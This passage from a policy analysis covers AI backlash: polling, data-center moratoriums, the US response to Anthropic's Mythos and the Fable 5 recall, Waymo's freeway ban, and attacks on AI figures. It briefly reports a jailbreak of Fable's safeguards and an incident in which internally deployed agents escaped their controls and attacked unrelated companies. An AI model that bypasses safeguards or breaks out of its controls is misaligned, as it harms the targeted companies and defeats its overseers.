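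Chinese opinion matters too, because in the model by Roussel and colleagues, fear of losing control did more to make a joint pause possible when it grew in China. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, including Ipsos's AI Monitor.

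The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Ipsos recruits its respondents online and warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. In American surveys, such people are also more optimistic about AI. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. The figures are weak evidence of whether the Chinese public would welcome a joint pause, because the question was about products, and somebody can enjoy a chatbot and still fear superintelligence.

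### Opinion before the disruption

American opinion of AI has already shifted without mass unemployment. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March 2026 that 55 percent of respondents thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes in the annual Bentley-Gallup survey improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults.

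YouGov's May poll allows a rough guess at how opinion would change if job losses spread. A quarter of Americans were very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depended on, and 74 percent of this group were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35 percent of people who were not worried at all. If everyone became very worried and the relationship held, overall pessimism would rise from 51 to 74 percent. It might not hold, because pessimism may cause some of the worry, and people who have lost their jobs may care much more about unemployment benefits than about AI's long-term effects.

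AI's importance to voters could change faster than their opinions about it. Trippenbach and colleagues compared Google searches over four years and found that an international summit and prominent warnings about extinction barely raised interest in AI regulation. Searches rose only in August 2025, after news of a 16-year-old's suicide. A poll taken a month earlier could not have predicted this. American unemployment was 4.2 percent when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote, and Leicht expects a pause on deployment at 10 percent. Between those two levels, voters might demand a halt to AI, a ban on replacing workers, or a large monthly payment, and current polls give little reason to think any one of these is more likely than the others.

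## Data-center opposition in 2025 and 2026: how much it has slowed AI

Opposition to data centers is so far the only large case of backlash affecting something AI companies need to make progress. By December 2026, hundreds of American communities had paused data-center construction. The likely delays outside Texas equal about three weeks of construction at the pace expected for 2027. State governments could cause much longer delays in 2028.

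### The spread of local moratoriums

A local moratorium usually lasts 6 to 12 months. The city, county or township stops accepting or approving applications while officials study the effects and write permanent rules. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) describes an early example, a 100-day pause that DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted in July 2025 because a developer wanted to build a campus on about 95 acres. The county cited diesel fumes, water use, noise and the risk of higher electricity rates.

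Other places soon did the same. Local governments adopted 8 new moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026, according to Bommarito's data, which Davis and Olson (2026) chart by month in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*.

The total is less certain. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found only 54 local moratoriums in July 2026, according to Duane Morris' *Local Governments Push Back Against Data Center Development*. ACEC's *Pausing Progress?* cites a tracker that listed 127 active restrictions at about the same time. In September, Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026) counted 632 jurisdictions. In October, Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave the figure in its title, and at the end of that month Davis and Olson wrote of "more than 300".

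The lowest figure is probably far too low, since Georgia alone had almost 40 by August, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The highest comes from a company that searches the agendas and minutes of thousands of local governments, so it finds small towns that newspapers overlook.

Counts also differ in what they include. Bommarito's total of 222 in April 2026 is mostly data-center moratoriums, but it also includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines, batteries and cryptocurrency mining. The dataset's website, *Moratorium Nation* (2026), shows that only 148 of the 222 were in force. Another 24 were pending or proposed, and 50 had ended or been replaced. A cumulative count of adopted moratoriums doesn't fall when old ones expire. Depending on the definition, a reasonable range for late 2026 is 300 to 600 local governments.

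The number has probably grown since the November elections. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026 and favored tighter controls in 46 of them. A week after the election, Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers", and Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause until the end of June 2027.

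The number of moratoriums is a poor measure of their effect. Boise had no applications for the kind of data center it banned. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a wider trend of governments restricting data centers before anyone proposes one. These bans may keep developers from applying, but a list of delayed projects would not include projects that were never proposed.

### Counting lost projects

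Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to data centers, adds up the value of projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Its best-known total, $64 billion, dates from early 2025. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (August 2026) linked that figure to more than 100 local bans and restrictions, nearly all of which came after the estimate. The total also makes no distinction between projects that officials rejected and projects that will open a few months late.

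Sightline Climate, a data company, checks whether the projects developers have announced for a given year show signs of construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts due in 2026 showed no signs of construction, while 5 gigawatts were being built. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. This method counts delays from every cause, including shortages of power and grid equipment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of opposition. Several news outlets cited Sightline's findings to claim that half of all data centers due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation, although Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations.

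SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts to investors and the industry, checks individual projects against local filings and satellite images. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline's list leans toward ambitious announcements by inexperienced developers. One company had promised to open part of a 5-gigawatt campus in 2026, but its website had little more than a contact button, and satellite images showed no work at the site. A project like that would have missed its opening date even without protests.

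Applications for electricity inflate the totals further. In April 2026, ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts from large new users, mostly data centers. The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 of the 410 gigawatts as phantom demand. One possible source is duplicate applications. A developer that wants to build one 1-gigawatt campus might apply for power in five places, then withdraw four of the applications once it chooses a site. A tracker that counts those withdrawals as canceled projects would record 4 gigawatts of cancellations, even if the developer built the whole campus.

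SemiAnalysis's method is the most careful of the three, but the firm has a commercial interest in showing that its rivals are wrong. The firm is also the source of most of the low estimates in the press, so the agreement among those estimates is not independent confirmation.

### Delays compared with the buildout

Davis and Olson report that New York's restrictions have delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of data-center capacity, while the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts worldwide in 2027. The delayed capacity is less than 2 percent of that total, but using a worldwide forecast slightly understates the effect. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) expects 33.8 gigawatts in the 20 largest state markets, and the capacity delayed in New York is about 3 percent of that.

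Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports SemiAnalysis's October count for local moratoriums. Developers planned about 21 gigawatts in areas with a moratorium, but only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, were likely to be late. The count leaves out the Texas permit freeze. The last column of the table shows how long the industry would take to build the delayed capacity at the forecast rate.

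| Likely delay | Forecast additions in 2027 | Share | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, nearly 1 GW | More than 50 GW worldwide | Under 2% | About a week |
| New York, nearly 1 GW | 33.8 GW in the 20 largest state markets | About 3% | 11 days |
| Moratorium areas, 2.3 GW | 38 GW | 6% | 22 days |

The delays are small because moratoriums are short and data centers take a long time to build. A project can take more than four years from land purchase to completion. Most projects in restricted areas already had legal protection or would not need the suspended approval until after the moratorium ended. About three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets is already under construction.

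Gan assumes that progress scales with the square root of research compute, so a developer that lost 6 percent of its research compute would progress about 3 percent more slowly. Even this estimate may be too high, because blocking a building doesn't reduce a developer's compute if there are no chips to put in it. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, think processors and memory could become the main shortage in 2027 or 2028.

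The forecast may be too high. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mention an investor, Brad Gerstner, who expects only about 25 gigawatts in 2027. New York's delay would then affect about 4 percent of the total, which is still small. They counter that more than 24 gigawatts are at an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses.

### New York, Maine and Texas

In July 2026, New York became the first state with a statewide moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order pausing environmental permits for larger data centers. The order affects new facilities that still need such a permit, but doesn't limit what companies can train in the data centers they already have. Other governors hesitated to follow. In *Coming to a county near you*, Aton (2026) found in August that cities and counties had taken the lead instead, and that most states had at least one local pause.

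Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the legislature's bill on April 24. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026), Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a development at a former mill in Jay. The moratorium would have barely affected AI, since Knuhtsen and colleagues put planned capacity in Maine at less than 5 megawatts (0.005 gigawatts), though they leave out projects they consider unlikely and may not have counted the one in Jay.

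Texas matters far more, with close to 30 percent of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data center that wanted to connect to the state's grid. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reports that approvals stopped in the meantime. The order was a smaller change than it sounded. A later article, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026), explains that ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals, and that Abbott changed the timetable and added requirements.

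On September 21, Abbott went further and told state environmental regulators to issue no data-center permits until the audits were complete. Less than a year earlier, during a visit by Google's chief executive, he had called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". He still lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a stricter moratorium.

Texas regulators were reviewing environmental permits for data centers again by November 17, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026). The freeze had lasted about eight weeks. *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (Focal News, 2026) reports that ERCOT had finished its audit and that regulators had already approved a major permit for SpaceX.

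The pause may soon return. Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised to stop new permits until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists her demands. Companies would have to hire union labor, give up non-disclosure agreements and prove that households would not pay more for electricity or water. The state would end subsidies, and communities would get a say in whether a data center is built.

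Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, about 18 of them in Texas. A freeze that began in late January would last about four months if it ended with the regular legislative session on May 31, or about seven if it continued until new laws took effect in late summer. If openings were spread evenly over 2028 and every Texas project slipped by the full length of the freeze, between 6 and 10.5 gigawatts would move into 2029, or 10 to 17 percent of the national total. The real figure would be lower, because some projects already have permits and others are now hurrying to get them. It could still easily be several times the delay from all the local moratoriums together.

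In October, Oregon also froze air and water permits until July 2027, extending an earlier freeze on the use of state land. Loudoun County, Virginia, is the world's largest data-center market. Bommarito reports that the county had concluded it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium, because Virginia does not give local governments that power. Its board voted to pause new applications in September 2026 anyway, according to a headline alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

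### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in southern New Mexico for Oracle, had one of the longest delays of any major AI project, even without a moratorium. The campus is part of Stargate, the program that builds data centers for OpenAI. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced the project's troubles through public filings.

The campus was supposed to generate its own electricity with gas turbines. In November 2025, the developers applied for permits for two separate power plants, each designed to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would trigger stricter rules. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the state postponed its decision by three months and ordered a public hearing.

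Oracle gave up on the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But fuel cells also run on gas, which would require a new pipeline. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. In May, federal regulators began a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it expected to hand over the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029.

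It is hard to say how much of this delay counts as backlash. The developers took a risk by designing the plants so close to the legal threshold and depending on an unapproved pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues say organized opposition slowed each step. They conclude that opponents rarely stop a well-funded project of this size, but can add enough months of hearings and permitting to make it miss its deadlines. Such delays could slow AI more than data-center bans in towns where nobody wants to build one.

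### Where the construction goes

A developer that loses a site can look for another. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* argues that the $785 billion the largest cloud companies plan to invest will move elsewhere rather than disappear. Iceotope works in the industry. Its claim is hard to check because companies rarely announce that one site replaces another. It is most plausible for small local bans, since a company can often build in a neighboring county.

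A statewide pause in Texas would be harder to escape. Other states would need spare land, power and equipment for up to 18 gigawatts, and developers that started again elsewhere would lose years of work. Foreign countries could not quickly absorb that much either, since SemiAnalysis forecasts only about 16 gigawatts for 2027 across the smaller American markets and the rest of the world combined. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, also found moratoriums in many jurisdictions around the world.

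Allied countries could still take some of the construction, as Leicht expects of Australia. Developers there also offer residents something in return. Barkin and colleagues cite a A$3.7 billion project in New South Wales for which AirTrunk proposed a A$37 million community package, 1 percent of the cost. If payments of that size can win over a hostile town, opposition will make AI slightly more expensive without slowing it much. But Iceotope notes that American communities have rejected even plans that included quieter equipment and cooling systems that reuse their water.

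Developers can also avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Jeremie Eliahou of SemiAnalysis called gas turbines the only near-term solution, because new nuclear and solar plants would take years to matter. But turbines pollute the air, so they need environmental permits. Abbott's August order held up grid connections, and his September order held up on-site power as well. Noise and fumes from turbines can also add to neighbors' objections, as happened with Project Jupiter.

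### Who loses the compute

A shortage of data centers slows AI research only if it leaves the companies doing the research short of compute. According to TBPN Digest, training still used most of the power that went to AI in January 2026, and its power use was growing about as fast as that of serving customers. If companies had to cut both in proportion, training would account for more than half of the cut. But a developer can protect its research by giving customers less compute. Training can also happen far from a model's users, so it is easier to move to another state than a service that has to respond instantly.

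Smaller companies are more exposed than the largest cloud companies. Over the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its 2026 forecast by only about 1 percent for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for space that companies rent from others. Bickerton cites analyses by Morgan Stanley, which named MARA Holdings, Cipher Digital and Galaxy Digital among the developers most exposed to Texas, and by Baird, which saw risks for Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power.

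A long slowdown could therefore concentrate AI among companies that already own large data centers. Some frontier developers would also be vulnerable because they rent theirs. A delay at Project Jupiter, for example, is a problem for Oracle first, but OpenAI also has to find the compute elsewhere.

### The federal moratorium bill

A national halt would prevent developers from moving to another state. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in March 2026. The Real News' *In a divided country, U.S. residents agree on one thing* describes their case that the rapid growth of data centers threatens millions of jobs and the health of the planet. When Sanders announced the plan, he also talked about existential risk and the political power that AI could take from ordinary people.

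Some people who share his fear of superintelligence opposed the bill that month. They thought it would do little, because existing data centers would keep running and companies would redirect their spending to getting more out of the chips they had or to power plants for when construction resumed. They guessed that a year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months, which is roughly in line with the six months calculated earlier for a year without growth in chips. They also saw no plan for using those months and expected the bill to have no effect on China.

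The critics worried more that Republicans might reject later proposals to monitor compute or negotiate a treaty if the public came to see AI safety as part of a left-wing environmental campaign. Many voters dislike data centers because of the water and electricity they use, and the critics thought some of these complaints were weak. They wanted campaigners to work on the monitoring and treaty proposals instead of opposing data centers.

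The part of this argument about political parties looks weaker after the 2026 campaign. Barkin and colleagues studied 20 nominees for governor in ten states. Nine wanted to pause data-center construction and the other 11 wanted to attach conditions to it, and the two parties divided about evenly. Texas's Republican governor froze permits. The worry that voters will connect AI safety with water bills is harder to dismiss, because the campaigns were largely about such local costs.

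One argument for the bill is that construction is easy to stop and, unlike a new algorithm, easy for inspectors to see. A national halt would also affect far more capacity than local ones, especially in 2028, because developers have not yet started building most of what they plan to open that year. Some critics conceded that the proposal could make a pause on AI itself seem less extreme, or that a delay of 6 to 12 months might leave important decisions to the president elected in 2028.

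How much a halt would improve safety depends largely on what would end it. Under Hinojosa's conditions for Texas, a company could hire union workers, pay for its own power lines, protect the water supply and then train a dangerous model in the finished building. A national moratorium would do more for safety if Congress tied its end to evidence about the models, or to working inspections of large training runs. But voters who care mainly about their bills might see no reason to keep the halt in place that long.

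### How well this brake works

Opposition to data centers has come too late to reduce AI computing capacity much in 2027, but it can still affect capacity in 2028. If AI systems begin to drive a fast takeoff before the end of 2027, they will run largely in data centers that opponents can no longer stop. On a slower timeline, the pauses that states adopt in the next few months could matter a good deal.

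The opposition is also poorly targeted at the danger, since it limits only how much compute companies can add. A town that blocks a data center that would store hospital records may not have slowed AI at all. Bommarito examined the texts of 348 moratoriums and found that 59 percent did not define the use they restricted and 77 percent contained no exemptions.

Drafting like this makes a moratorium easier to challenge in court and harder for companies to plan around. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a tied vote, and the council then approved a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5. Texas stopped permits, resumed them and may stop them again, all within about five months. But most local pauses have an end date, and officials can extend them or replace them with permanent rules, so they are easier to correct than an open-ended ban.

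Competition with China has done less to restrain the opposition than many people expected. Abbott had said that America must stay at the forefront of AI, but he froze permits when voters were angry about water and power. County commissioners have even less reason to worry about China, because their voters live beside the site. But so far the delays have been too small to end the United States' lead, so nobody knows how Washington would respond to a delay that could. States can also overrule their towns, and Bommarito found one state that had already limited local moratoriums for a particular type of project.

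Local governments have mostly used the time to study zoning, noise and water. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoriums work only if officials use them to gather data, make companies more open and bring legislators, industry and residents together. Some of this could help with oversight, though none of it is alignment research. Under public pressure, Amazon's cloud division and Google have begun to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept their projects secret. Governments that wanted to limit large training runs would first need to know where the big data centers are and who uses them.

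## Sudden government action and political violence: cases so far

People who expect backlash to bring chaos worry that a national government can act within hours of a scare, whereas town councils usually hold hearings before they block a data center. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to take its newest AI model away from hundreds of millions of users in a single day.

### The dispute over warning shots

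Before 2026, people who wanted governments to restrain AI disagreed about whether a scare would help. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treated the response to COVID-19 as a test. In early 2021, he had urged people who worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. He thought that if governments could not ban experiments that make germs more dangerous after a pandemic had killed millions, they would not restrain AI either. By late 2022, the United States was still funding such experiments. Soares expected AI to be much harder to restrain, because only a few researchers cared about the germ experiments, while large companies stood to profit from AI and its danger was more difficult to explain.

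Commenters replied that the pandemic was only one case. Governments had acted forcefully after the September 11 attacks, before the Y2K computer bug could do damage, and after the collapse of the Soviet Union, when the American Nunn-Lugar program helped secure its nuclear weapons. One commenter suggested that governments are likely to act when a sudden harm could affect the decision-makers personally and they already have an available response, a good political story, and influential advisers. Another thought a scare might persuade AI companies to slow down even if no law changed. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so a government that only matched its best past performance would still fail.

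*AI scares and changing public beliefs* is more hopeful. It describes how the hostile behavior of Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot, seemed to make some skeptics take AI's dangers more seriously. Most people did not yet have firm views on these dangers, and opinions did not follow party lines. The essay warns that campaigners could still lose this advantage, as happened with climate change, when much of the American public grew more skeptical even as the evidence got stronger.

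Both essays could be right, since a scare can change what people believe without changing what governments do. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that an event works as a warning only for people who have already thought about what it would mean. It argues that several earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. How well officials have prepared may therefore matter as much as how badly an event frightens them.

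### Mythos and the June order

The scare that changed American policy came from a demonstration of what an AI model could do, rather than from a disaster. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the company gave 50 organizations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their software.

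Mythos met most of the commenter's conditions for action. Leicht told ChinaTalk that many alarmed banks contacted the Treasury, which drew in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was already leading work on AI policy, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos sped up that work. Wiles and other officials met Amodei in April. None of this required public pressure, so the case is evidence about how officials act when they are frightened, rather than about voter backlash.

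The officials also pressed for federal agencies to get more access to the model so that the agencies could test their own networks. But the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organizations access, partly for security reasons and partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve everyone, including the government.

In early May, the administration seemed ready to impose strict controls. It signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. The next day, Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said the White House might make developers prove that new models were safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

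The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days and that the final order allowed 30.

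The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to those models and work with it to choose the partners who would receive them next. The order also told agencies to strengthen their own computer systems and created a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It expressly did not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models.

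The order was a fairly well-designed response to Mythos. If defenders get a powerful hacking tool a month before everyone else, they can repair many of the flaws it finds. The order also came while few organizations had the model, and a president can amend or revoke an executive order at any time. It did little to slow AI, which was not its purpose.

### The recall of Fable 5

One week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on June 11 that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It also reports that at least five other companies called senior officials.

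Officials spent much of Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

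The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique consisted largely of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that foreigners could still use. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

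These sources are not neutral, because Anthropic had a product to defend and had given Moussouris the report. But officials have published little evidence for their side, and much of their complaint concerns the company's behavior. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told the company its release would be the first test case for the June order. The rules for that test were unfinished, because the framework the June order called for did not exist yet.

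The government restored access to Mythos for a group of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes an uneasy truce in which Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future models before release.

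Even if the danger was real, the recall came late. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and a source close to the company said nobody objected. Officials could have asked for a delay before June 9 instead of removing a model that hundreds of millions of people already had. The order was also poorly targeted, because a rule about foreigners cut off Americans who were using the model to defend their systems. The order was easy to reverse, but the threat of another recall remained. Bove notes that this threat could have complicated Anthropic's plans to go public.

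The recall had little effect on the work that matters most for takeoff. Anthropic could still train stronger models, although the ban on foreign staff presumably disrupted some internal research. Taking a product offline can also free up compute for research. By Gan's equation, Anthropic would have gained about a week of progress if it had moved all its customers' compute into capability research for 19 days. Any actual gain must have been much smaller, since customers could keep using the company's other models.

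### From a voluntary framework to unofficial licensing

The Fable recall changed how other companies behaved. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to partners vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, and warns that such limits could help Chinese competitors. Within a month, the administration had used three quite different methods to influence a release.

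| | June order | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Voluntary framework | Export controls | Pressure on the company |
| Could the developer refuse? | Yes | No | In theory |
| Immediate effect | None until agencies wrote the framework | Everyone lost access | Only vetted partners got access |

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, argued that a supposedly voluntary program had become compulsory approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, similarly called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system with no basis in existing law. But officials did not need such a system once companies knew that export controls could shut down a model the same day.

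Agencies finished the framework by early August, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, to stop publishing its reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

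Companies in the program now have more warning than Anthropic had in June. But Congress and the public can't judge whether the tests are adequate, and a later president could drop them without outsiders knowing exactly what had ended. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends legislation for this reason. Anthropic also wants a law and says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

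### Did a lack of preparation cause the overreaction?

Leicht told ChinaTalk that the government overreacted because it had ignored AI's progress and had not developed the expertise or the means for a smaller intervention. He also thinks chance played a large part, since Bessent became involved only because the banks happened to call the Treasury. The next response could be quite different if different people are involved.

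The claim about expertise is only partly right. CAISI already existed, and Anthropic had worked with federal officials on testing models for nearly two years. The government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had people who could have assessed Amazon's report, but no procedure requiring officials to wait for that assessment.

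Officials also had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would get a low score on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work. A government could agree in advance to demand a fix for a low score and a recall only for a very high one. This scale would have been most useful on that Friday morning, when officials and the company were arguing about whether to act.

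Leicht's other criticism, that the rules are built around cyberattacks, matches the text of the order, which covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. Early access makes sense for cyberattacks because defenders can patch software before the release. Leicht points out that it would do little against a model that could design new pathogens, because nobody could develop and stockpile vaccines against all of them in time. In practice, the government may look at more than cyberattacks, since Anthropic has promised early access to models that advance any ability relevant to national security, though it is not required to provide it.

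### The Hugging Face incident

The order is weakest against loss of control inside a company. Its 30-day period comes before a developer gives a model to trusted partners, so it may never apply to a model that stays inside the company. A developer can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but does not have to.

Leicht's example of this danger is what he calls the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models for download. He told ChinaTalk that it involved losing control of a model deployed only internally, but gave no other details. It may be the episode Amodei described, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task.

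The government's reaction is hard to identify. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed its framework weeks after "rogue agents breached companies". But the June order had already set an August 1 deadline, so agencies would have had to finish at about that time anyway. The order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it is much less clear what prosecutors could do about an agent whose developer never told it to attack anyone.

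After the agents escaped their controls, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. LawAI reports that Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, more insight into internal deployment, and a government response plan ready before the next major incident. These measures would address the danger more directly than recalling a public product. In June, a model went offline within a day over a jailbreak that may have been harmless. The agents' break-ins at companies, by contrast, led mainly to proposals for better reporting.

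This supports a narrower version of Soares's argument. Governments respond to AI scares, but most readily to dangers that fit the agencies and powers they already have. For example, export controls fit hacking by malicious foreigners better than any existing power fits an American company losing control of its own software.

### Waymo and a narrower kind of restriction

California's action against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was much more limited. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets, where it was giving more than half a million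 rides a week.

The state acted before anyone was injured, by Waymo's account, and restricted only the kind of road where the problem had appeared. It can lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its cars recognize closures. A fix may take time. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported at the end of November that one of two new recalls still had no remedy.

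Even a narrow restriction can cause harm. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Barring the cars from freeways could therefore cause some injuries if passengers switch to human drivers there. But an average over all kinds of driving does not show that the cars can handle a closed freeway, and the restriction leaves most of their safety benefit in place.

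California had advantages that federal officials lacked in June. It already issued permits for driverless cars, so it could restrict one use without banning the rest. Police could see the failures happen, and nobody had to decide whether a secret report was alarming. This fits Leicht's view that better-prepared governments overreact less. California's approach would be hard to copy for frontier research, though, because a company can keep a car off the freeway much more easily than it can remove one dangerous ability from a model its researchers use for everything.

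### Attacks on people

Some of the disorder has been violent. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) describes three attacks on people's homes. In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and two days later two other people fired at his door. Nobody was reported hurt in either attack. At about the same time, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had recently approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

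The attackers may have had different motives. The 20-year-old who threw the Molotov cocktail had joined an online chat group for Pause AI supporters and written about existential risk. The note at Gibson's home was about a building. The essay gives no motive for the two people who shot at Altman's door. These few cases therefore don't show that one movement was behind the violence.

Most prominent people in AI safety condemned the attacks on Altman, including some of his harshest critics. The reaction on Instagram was different, and the essay predicts that some disillusioned young people will see AI executives as justified targets. But social media comments are a poor measure of public opinion, because shocked people may say nothing while a few angry users post repeatedly.

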